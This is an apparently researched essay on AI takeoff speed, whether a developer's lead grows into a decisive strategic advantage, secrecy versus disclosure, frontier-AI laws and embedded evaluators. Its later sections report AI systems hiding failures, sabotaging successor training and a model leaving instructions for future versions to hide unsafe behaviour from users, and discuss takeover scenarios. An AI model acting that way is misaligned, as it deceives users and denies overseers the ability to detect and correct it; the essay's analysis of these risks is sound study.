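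All these estimates also measure how much more people get done, but researchers' work is only one input to research. If experiments are another large input, a fourfold gain in staff output raises research effort by less than fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort, without relying on surveys. The effect should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies. An older study implies that this measure is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would barely be enough. But that study dates from 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues had to combine results for different tasks and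 different generations of models. Also, no company publishes the share of its research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, but the relevant figure is the gain from the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. AI could therefore have been well below the threshold on average and close to it by the end. Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They appear to rely on this calculation, so their view is not separate evidence.

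Based on the calculation, a self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by mid-2026. The calculation isn't accurate enough to show whether one was a few months or two years away.

### Measurements inside the companies

AI is taking over research work very quickly, according to the companies' own figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". It used its own models to rate the work, so the percentages themselves may be unreliable, but a constant bias wouldn't explain such a large rise.

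AI systems are getting better at some of the judgement in research too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions by people and Claude in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than people half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

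The pace of AI progress has changed much less. Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's October assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as the year before, but the index for the best models from all companies shows no doubling. The difference may be because Anthropic was catching up with or overtaking its competitors, or because the change is too recent to show in the index.

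Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, but much of that help is with writing code, and a developer with eight times as much code still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

OpenAI's results are similarly mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam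 judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. If he is right, some of the rise in benchmark scores has not carried over to the work that would drive a feedback loop. Epoch AI's trial in November, in which no model met its standard for an employee, also supports this, although it covered Epoch AI's own work and not the training of frontier models.

Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In August 2025, METR asked experts and elite forecasters about the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median forecaster said 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's prediction is compatible with the survey results, because a system could build its successor by itself without doing so faster than people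 had.

### Evidence that fits both views

Much of this record is what Christiano would have predicted. Useful but limited AI came first, several companies have it, and general ability has risen steadily. But Yudkowsky also expected precursors, and his claim was about what happens after some threshold. Byrnes's prediction is even harder to test against this record, because none of the charts include the kind of AI he has in mind.

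So far, AI's economic effects have been closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected, on average, that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Christiano expected large economic effects before the most powerful systems arrived, and those effects may still come. By his test, takeoff has not started, so we can't yet judge whether it is slow or fast.

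The modest speed-up inside the companies is also consistent with both gradual and sudden progress. On Hanson's view, the process has many parts, and improving one quickly exposes the next obstacle. People who expect a sudden takeoff think the last few human tasks are holding everything back, so the pace will jump when AI can do those too. Both sides expect only a small speed-up when AI does a quarter of the work. They disagree about what happens as AI's share rises from 90% to 100%, and no company has got that far.

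The close race between the leading companies fits Hanson's view of how innovations spread. But it isn't strong evidence against a runaway leader, because the argument that a leader could pull away applies only once a developer has a human-level system.

A clear bend in the capabilities index would be more informative, especially at a company whose supply of chips wasn't growing. If progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the leading model would be only about four points above the old trend after three months. Epoch AI would probably need several new models to rule out noise, and a fast takeoff could be over by then. If the leading company had stopped releasing its best models, the public index would show the company's progress levelling off.

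## Whether a lead in time grows into a larger lead

Bostrom thought the outcome depended on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading projects. If takeoff lasts a week and the second project is six months behind, the leader has a superintelligent system long before its rival has a human-level one. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for nearly all of that time, probably along with those of several others. If takeoff lasts a few months, either outcome is possible.

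According to Katja Grace's summary, the leading project in Bostrom's historical examples was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The leading American AI companies have recently been closer than that, and none has held the lead for more than about ten weeks. For one of them to complete its takeoff before the next began, takeoff would have to take less than ten weeks.

Bostrom thought the leader could end up far ahead even when takeoffs overlapped. Even a follower that watched the leader closely could need months to change its approach. A member of Grace's reading group asked why a government that had the leader's code couldn't run it. Another suggested that the code might suit different hardware, and that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing. Such delays would probably last weeks or months, so they matter mostly if takeoff is very fast.

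### Competing with the rest of the world

A common objection is that no single project can out-innovate everyone else combined. In 2014, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion that even that gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

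AI companies have grown a great deal since then. A company spending $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's recent rate for compute and infrastructure, would need a 250-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion, which is still less than a tenth of world output.

Grace made a related point about the period before Bostrom's crossover, when most of a system's improvement still comes from outside the project. If outsiders are improving that system quickly, they are presumably improving their own systems about as quickly.

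One reader replied that a project could dominate the world without having half the world economy, perhaps by outmatching the major armies or stealing what others produced. Christiano thought a very productive company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob the world without serious consequences.

Kokotajlo answered the objection in 2019 with the model of public and private discoveries described earlier. In that model, the leader can have access to more ideas than anyone else without producing most of them.

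Kokotajlo applied this to a gradual takeoff, which Christiano had described as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

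In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet" and keep their discoveries while still reading everyone else's. The leader starts a year ahead, and sales, spying and leaks reduce this to six months by the middle of the takeoff. At that speed, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. (Kokotajlo wrote 15 to 150, which doesn't match his own assumptions.)

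England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets better, because a company leaks less than a whole economy and would need to keep them for only a few years.

Christiano objected that a project that refused to sell its technology would have less money to develop it further. Kokotajlo had pointed to DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company, as evidence that investors would wait. He later accepted that relying on patient investors might not work in a very fast-growing economy, because a backer who could afford the project one year might be too poor, by comparison, the next.

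### Kokotajlo's correction

Many commenters attacked the claim that the leader could keep its lead, but Kokotajlo thought none had found his actual mistake. He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas and then treated it as a lead in time, as he explained in early 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has 120 discoveries its rival lacks, and that the rival gains 10 a month. The rival is then a year behind. If faster public research lets the rival gain 100 a month, the same 120 discoveries give a lead of only 1.2 months. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to keep 1,200 discoveries to itself.

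Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. The comparison holds if every project keeps all its discoveries private. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it's as if a strong wind provided most of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks greatly.

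He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. In the comments, he said the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion.

The correction may be less damaging than that. One commenter asked whether a decisive advantage would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The commenter had a good point, because armies fight with whatever they have at the time. In the example above, the leader still has 120 discoveries that its rival lacks, even after its lead in time has shrunk to 1.2 months.

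Whether a lead grows also depends on where the acceleration comes from. The wind in Kokotajlo's analogy represents public research, but a developer with human-level AI would get most of its progress from its own automated researchers. He still thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage.

### Two projects three months apart

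The growth equation used earlier for AI research can describe a takeoff with no wind at all. Suppose two identical projects have the same fixed number of chips, nothing leaks between them, and the follower fully automates its research three months after the leader. Each starts with an efficiency of 1, and efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which means tripling in a year if the rate stayed constant. After $t$ years the leader's efficiency is

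$$A(t) = \left[1 - 1.1(\lambda-\beta)\,t\right]^{-\frac{1}{\lambda-\beta}}$$

The follower's efficiency at the same moment is $A(t-0.25)$, because it follows the same path a quarter of a year later. Dividing the first by the second gives the leader's advantage:

| Years since the leader started | Advantage if λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Advantage if λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 times | 1.31 times |
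| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.26 times |
| 2 | 1.60 times | 1.21 times |
| 3 | 2.12 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 | 6.6 times | 1.16 times |

The lead time is three months in every row. The leader's advantage is the progress it made in its most recent three months, so the advantage grows when progress accelerates and shrinks when progress slows.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI systems set the pace of AI research, any gap between the leader and the others "could only grow over time". The right-hand column is a counterexample. AI does all the research there too, but the gap shrinks because the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the workforce.

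Even in the accelerating case, the advantage grows slowly for the first two years. Most of the increase comes in the fourth year, when the leader's efficiency reaches about 40,000 times its starting value and is about six months from becoming infinite in the equation. A real project might hit one of the limits on software progress before then.

The lead grows much more if takeoff starts faster. Suppose research becomes eight times as fast on the day each project automates it, which is Davidson and Houlden's median guess. The leader is then 18 times as efficient as the follower when the follower automates its own research, instead of 1.33 times. Three months later, in the accelerating case, the leader is about 2,200 times as efficient. The lead time is still three months, but the whole takeoff now lasts less than seven months. In this model, as in Bostrom's argument, the leader's advantage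 therefore depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects.

In the fading case, the eightfold start gives the leader a 6.2-fold advantage when the follower begins, which falls to 3.8-fold three months later. So a leader could have a large temporary advantage without self-sustaining acceleration.

All these numbers are consistent with the 2013 sceptic's expectation that everything would go faster for all players, because neither project gains time on the other.

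### Leaks and stolen models

If the follower could learn each of the leader's discoveries within a month, its lag would fall from three months to one. The leader's advantage in year four of the accelerating case would then be a factor of about 2 instead of 6.6.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models leaks as a steady flow. The follower advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and also closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader advances at a constant speed $\nu$, the gap moves towards

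$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

If a leader gains 10 units of capability a month, a follower gains 2 from its own research, and 10% of the gap leaks to the follower each month, the gap settles at 80 units, or eight months of the leader's work. If both research speeds rise tenfold and the leak rate stays the same, the gap settles at 800 units, which is still eight months of work at the leader's faster pace. If the leak rate also rises tenfold, the gap stays at 80 units, which is 0.8 months of work at that pace.

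Kokotajlo's guess that leaks would become only slightly more frequent is therefore very important. However, a gap takes time to settle, and with a leak rate of 10% a month, a six-month takeoff would end long before the gap settled.

Leaks help a follower get close to the leader but help it much less to overtake, because less is left to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has to do more and more of the remaining work itself. If the follower has the same amount of compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and the six- and twelve-month figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project.

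Parker Whitfill, one of the economists who estimated the returns to research effort, has questioned whether self-improvement secures a lead at all. If a developer's sixth model trains its seventh, and the seventh trains its eighth, a rival that gets hold of the eighth can use it to train a ninth. The rival would then be ahead without having done any of the work on the seventh or eighth. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how the developer could stop its models from helping competitors, by legal or technical means.

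Keeping the best model internal would stop rivals from buying access to it, but not from stealing it. If λ were 0.6, a thief with a tenth as many chips as the leader could use the stolen model to improve software about a quarter as fast as the leader does. Whitfill's doubt is therefore most serious when the rival has plenty of compute, as another large AI company or a major government might.

### Compute, ceilings and better methods

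A difference in compute can matter more than the original head start. Suppose the follower has half the leader's chips in the accelerating example with the original starting pace. It can run only half as many AI researchers, so its software progress is about 66% as fast as the leader's at the same level of efficiency. By year four the leader is nearly 800 times as efficient, and the lag has grown from three months to more than two years.

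So far, America's much larger supply of chips has kept it only months ahead of China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes the lack of a durable lead partly to rapid gains in computational efficiency, which reduce the computing power needed to catch up. This is good evidence that more chips don't guarantee a large lead. But people have still been doing most of the research, and Chinese developers have been able to learn from American models. Chips would matter more if AI running on them did the research and the leader had stopped selling its best model.

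A ceiling on software progress helps the follower. If the fixed chips can support at most a million-fold gain in efficiency, the leader in the accelerating example reaches that limit after 51 months. It is then about 23 times as efficient as the follower, but the follower reaches the same limit three months later and the gap disappears. Returns would probably decline before the limit, so the gap would peak earlier and lower. The leader would have to use its advantage before the follower caught up, perhaps to obtain more chips.

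The follower might also start from a better method. If its first automated researchers were twice as efficient as the leader's had been, it would skip about seven months of work at the leader's early pace. It could then start three months late and still be about four months ahead. But by year four the leader doubles its efficiency in about 26 days, so a twofold gain would no longer make up a three-month lag. By then a follower would need a much larger breakthrough, such as the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects.

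### What a capability gap would buy

The strongest version of the argument requires the leader to turn its research advantage into a decisive strategic advantage, because a lead in algorithmic efficiency doesn't by itself give a developer military or political power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a lead in time to superintelligence would grow into a larger lead. He mainly compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

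Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's technological advantage. He also thought a lead of only months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion was fast enough, because the leader could, for instance, hack and disable a rival's forces.

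By the same arithmetic, a three-month lead would match the coalition's advantage only if military technology advanced 80 to 120 times as fast as normal. AI research might speed up that much before weapons development did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the speed of takeoff from how fast AI spreads through the economy, since rapid progress inside a laboratory might have no immediate effect outside it.

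The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the time needed to build weapons. The coalition already had thousands of aircraft, tanks and missiles that its members had spent decades building, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. A developer with a new missile design would still have to build the missiles. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the view, based on earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. They argue that because robotics is progressing slowly, AI may not speed up manufacturing enough in the short term.

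The early nuclear age is an example of this delay. In mid-1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had only about nine. A member of Grace's reading group thought it could have used its monopoly to dominate the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can test either claim, but the United States did not automatically gain control of the world by having the bomb first.

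A technological lead may not achieve a political aim either. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001. It quickly drove them from power, but they retook the country twenty years later.

Hacking is an important exception to the problem of production time, because a developer can copy a cyberweapon as soon as it works. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But they note that advances in fields that favour defence could make the world more stable.

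A small group can sometimes gain control of a much larger one without matching its resources. Reading-group members discussed how a few hundred Spaniards defeated the Aztec and Inca empires. The Spaniards had better weapons, but they also took hostages, relied on many local allies and benefited from epidemics. Kokotajlo replied that a powerful AI would have local allies too, since it could advise one side in a human conflict.

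This was part of Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano, who accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo thought a company might take over the US government through lobbying and activism that its technology had made much more effective, rather than through war. This plan would need little manufacturing but would depend on human institutions failing to react.

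An economic advantage would take longer to build. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps growing because a developer or country deploys AI, earns money from it and reinvests the money. Secrecy would hinder this process, as it would the investment loop described earlier.

It is also uncertain how large a gap the leader would need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a system far more advanced than today's might defeat anyone with today's AI, but not a rival whose system is only slightly worse. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a leader at level 30 might need its rivals to be at level 15, and might gain very little if they were at level 29. In the example with the original starting pace, the follower always stays just three months of work behind.

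They also argue that the developer gains an advantage only if it keeps control of its AI. An intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely because people have less time to find and correct problems. If the developer loses control, the lead could belong to the AI system or to nobody in particular, and the developer might be no safer than its rivals.

### How rivals could respond

The follower in these examples simply continues its own research. A follower that expected to fall under someone else's power would probably try harder.

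A company that is behind could join forces with others. In the accelerating example, two companies three months behind the leader would overtake it about nine months after its takeoff began if they combined their chips and methods perfectly. If research became eight times as fast at the start, the leader's takeoff would last less than seven months, so the same alliance would be too late. A government could make the alliance larger by ordering several companies to work together.

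Kokotajlo thought coalitions to share AI research would be harder to form than trade alliances, because AI progress depended on a few exceptional people talking face to face, whereas an economy depends on millions. He also thought a large coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader. Christiano thought exceptional individuals mattered less, and expected a coalition to look much like the existing world economy, with members buying and selling one another's technology. His view looks stronger if chips and capital matter more than individual insight, as they seem to for today's AI.

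A nuclear-armed rival could resist more directly, by threatening to retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it both produced a sudden leap in military power and stopped a nuclear power from making that threat credibly. The leap would have to be sudden because other states could keep up with gradual gains.

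Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones, and mass-producing interceptors. He cited the interception of "99%" of about 300 missiles that Iran launched at Israel as evidence that missile defence can already be very good. But if 1% of 300 nuclear missiles got through, they could destroy three cities. The leader would have to trust a system it had never tested in a real nuclear war, and a small error could kill millions of people. A lead of months would also leave very little time to build the drones and interceptors.

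A rival would also have a reason to act first if it expected the leader to make its nuclear deterrent useless. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this to Russia learning that America will have nuclear weapons in a year. Russia could surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. Once America had the weapons, it would have to decide whether to attack before Russia got its own.

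Katzke and Futerman think a threatened state might try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons. The attacker would be betting that the other side wouldn't start a nuclear war in response. It would have to attack before the system was finished, since a decisive advantage would by definition make later resistance hopeless. They list three circumstances in which a country could race for superintelligence without a significant risk of such a conflict:

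- Its adversaries don't understand how important superintelligence is.
- It can keep the project secret.
- Its adversaries believe they can still win the race.

Katzke and Futerman thought a project of the necessary size probably couldn't be kept secret, though a developer could hide its progress more easily than its data centres. A short takeoff would also help the developer, because a government might need weeks to decide whether to attack. But a government that had prepared an attack in advance might act on much weaker evidence.

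Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called mutually assured AI malfunction. Each major power would refrain from building superintelligence because it expected the others to sabotage or attack the project. Ideally, no one would have to carry out the threat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a system might slow progress for a while but probably couldn't stop it permanently. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a project work without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Sabotage could also become harder if AI systems found and fixed most security flaws, which might leave missiles as the only credible threat.

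In their example of how this could go wrong, a government mistakenly believes that a rival is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. The government might then fire missiles at the data centre and risk a nuclear war over a system that wasn't there.

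## Whether secrecy would be safer than disclosure

Hiding a project can frighten a rival into attacking it, but publishing everything would give the rival the technology. The policy that best protects a leader's advantage may not be the safest for everyone else, and people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous have disagreed about whether secrecy or disclosure is safer.

### The argument for keeping methods secret

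The case for secrecy draws heavily on Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms. He judges openness by its effect on the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good.

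Openness about methods puts more developers close to the front of a race, because developers with the same algorithms differ only in compute and data. Bostrom imagines a developer whose AI is fully functional but needs another six months of work on its controls. With an eight-month lead, the developer can do that work and still finish first, but with a two-month lead it will end up four months behind a rival that skips the work. The safe version might also run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, and only a developer with a long lead could accept that slowdown.

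A crowded field is also more likely to include a reckless developer. Suppose each developer near the front has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. Ten developers would also find it harder than two to agree to slow down together. A developer can't take back a method once it has published it, so anyone with enough chips can use the method, including a hostile state. Bostrom worries particularly about technologies that favour attack over defence, such as an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make but very expensive to protect against.

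*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports a separate argument for secrecy about capabilities. In its formal model of an AI race, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival just ahead may skimp on safety to overtake it. The paper assumes that whoever builds the first powerful AI wins, which makes skimping more tempting than it would be if second place were worth having.

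Secrecy helps only if it gives the leader enough extra time and the leader spends that time on safety. The top American companies already keep many of their methods secret, yet none of them could pause for six months and stay ahead.

### What Bostrom would keep open

Bostrom saw reasons for developers not to hide everything. He thought people could fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. Outside experts might correct that bias. They might also care relatively more about safety, since everyone benefits from it, while a developer's staff have personal reasons to make the system more powerful.

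Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this reason for helping to found OpenAI, and argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would keep any one of them under control, because systems built from the same published design might share the same flaw. He also noted that competition among humans did little to protect other hominid species.

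It is hard to predict who would gain power if algorithms were public. Chips would matter more, which would favour governments and companies that are already rich. But if an intelligence explosion needed only one more idea on top of the published ones, a small group would have a better chance of finding it first than if every developer had to make all the discoveries for itself.

Bostrom therefore reached different conclusions about different kinds of openness:

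| Openness about | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Could dangerously tighten the final stage of the race, but costs less early on |
| Safety techniques and risks | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, since it builds trust |

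Openness about capabilities would also show a government when and where to intervene if it wanted to take over a project. Openness about code would make a takeover harder, because more people in more countries would have the technology.

A developer could publish its methods while advanced AI was far off and stop when the race became dangerous. OpenAI has roughly followed this course. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't firmly committed to sharing. Bostrom thought a firm commitment would be valuable, because rivals who expected to benefit even if they lost the race would have less reason to put speed before safety.

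### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Kokotajlo once thought openness was bad because it would cause an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He changed his mind, he explained in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, partly because he now believed that this race was largely happening anyway and that a serious slowdown would need international coordination. He wrote that he had also thought of openness too simply, as a choice between publishing the weights and hiding everything, and had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He used to think the answer was for good people to get AGI first, but now expected that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

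Kokotajlo's main objection to secrecy is that too few people would be looking for mistakes. A few dozen would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so their colleagues did calculations to check. Kokotajlo expects equally high-stakes arguments in an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. For instance, researchers might propose retraining a system so that they could monitor its thinking, without being sure this would work. The leaders would then have to decide whether to spend time and money on retraining and accept a less capable system.

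Some failures are hard to find because the AI tries to hide them. Kokotajlo thinks one such failure could be catastrophic once AI systems are more capable than people and have wide access to a company's computers. A hurried, largely automated project would probably have several. In a milder example reported by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol started leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

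If the AI turned out to be trustworthy, the same small group would have unprecedented power. Its members might intend to share that power but fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions. They could ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial.

Kokotajlo would not publish the weights, because he doesn't want terrorists to have them. He suggests that chief executives promise not to train AGI in secret, and that company commitments and government rules require a developer to:

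- publish its best internal scores once its systems reach a set level on certain benchmarks
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it is still using internally
- publish a safety case, which is a document explaining why the developer believes it isn't endangering the public, and keep it up to date
- let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission

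He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems. The same small group would make the decisions, but would hear from a wider range of people first. He is less confident about the particular measures than about the general argument.

### Who learns what

Bostrom and Kokotajlo disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Bostrom worries most about publishing methods and Kokotajlo mostly wants developers to reveal capabilities and risks. Each kind of disclosure gives different information to the public and to rivals:

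| The developer reveals | The public and government learn | A rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test scores | How capable the best system is | That this level is achievable, and how far behind it is |
| A safety case | Which dangers the developer has checked for | A little about the system, but not how to build it |
| Access for outside researchers | Failures that the developer missed | Answers it could use for distillation |
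| Code and methods | Enough for experts to check the research | How to build a similar system |
| Weights | Everything outside testing can reveal | The system itself |

Disclosing test scores and safety cases seems to offer the most benefit for the risk. A government can't respond to an intelligence explosion that it doesn't know about. Knowing that something is possible can help a rival reproduce it, as happened with AlphaFold 2, but the rival still has to find the method.

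Giving 10,000 researchers access is riskier. Ten dishonest researchers, each sending 1,000 questions a day, could collect 150,000 answers in 15 days, the same number Anthropic accused DeepSeek of taking from Claude. Monitoring might catch them, and the developer could limit how many questions each person asked. A panel of a few hundred carefully chosen experts would be safer but less likely to find rare failures.

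A government with good spies may learn about the system despite the secrecy, as Stalin's did with the atomic bomb, while the public, most legislators and independent safety researchers remain ignorant. Kokotajlo therefore thinks people exaggerate how much disclosure would help the Chinese government. This is a good argument for publishing scores and safety cases, but a weaker one for publishing anything that would help a small company or terrorist group without good spies.

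### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly covers internal use. A developer has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the act defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one.

However, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. The act also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious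 dangers to the authorities.

California's officials may learn that a developer considers its internal systems risky, but the state's AI law doesn't require the developer to report how much of its research is done by AI. The final version of New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

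The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also suggests that a company's model isn't on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

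An AI system that does most of the research for a company's commercial models might well be essential to a product, so lawyers could argue either way. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. But its main risk report is tied to the model's release, so a developer could use a model internally for months before having to submit the report.

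These gaps support Chan and colleagues' judgement that mandatory reporting doesn't adequately cover automated AI research. They want governments to consider requiring developers to report standard figures on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI workers. Developers would also report incidents and explain how they decide to use an AI system more widely. The figures would go to governments and outside auditors, so rivals wouldn't necessarily see them.

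Chan and colleagues also suggest putting independent auditors inside some AI companies, much as American regulators place inspectors at nuclear power stations. They warn that a government could abuse stronger powers, for example by slowing research at every company except one it favoured.

The public can also learn what happened inside a company through a court case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit over an incident comes too late to stop it, and an intelligence explosion lasting a few months could be over before the trial.

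### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine a secret system without the company publishing its methods. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the leading companies to embed evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the usual tests before release aren't enough. An AI system may do harm while the company is using it internally, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Its safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use, and evaluators can't check those by testing only the finished model.

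Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined pieces of information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what was removed.

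For its earlier investigation of AI research at Anthropic, published in November, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is Bostrom's argument against openness about methods, though McCandlish acknowledged that secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

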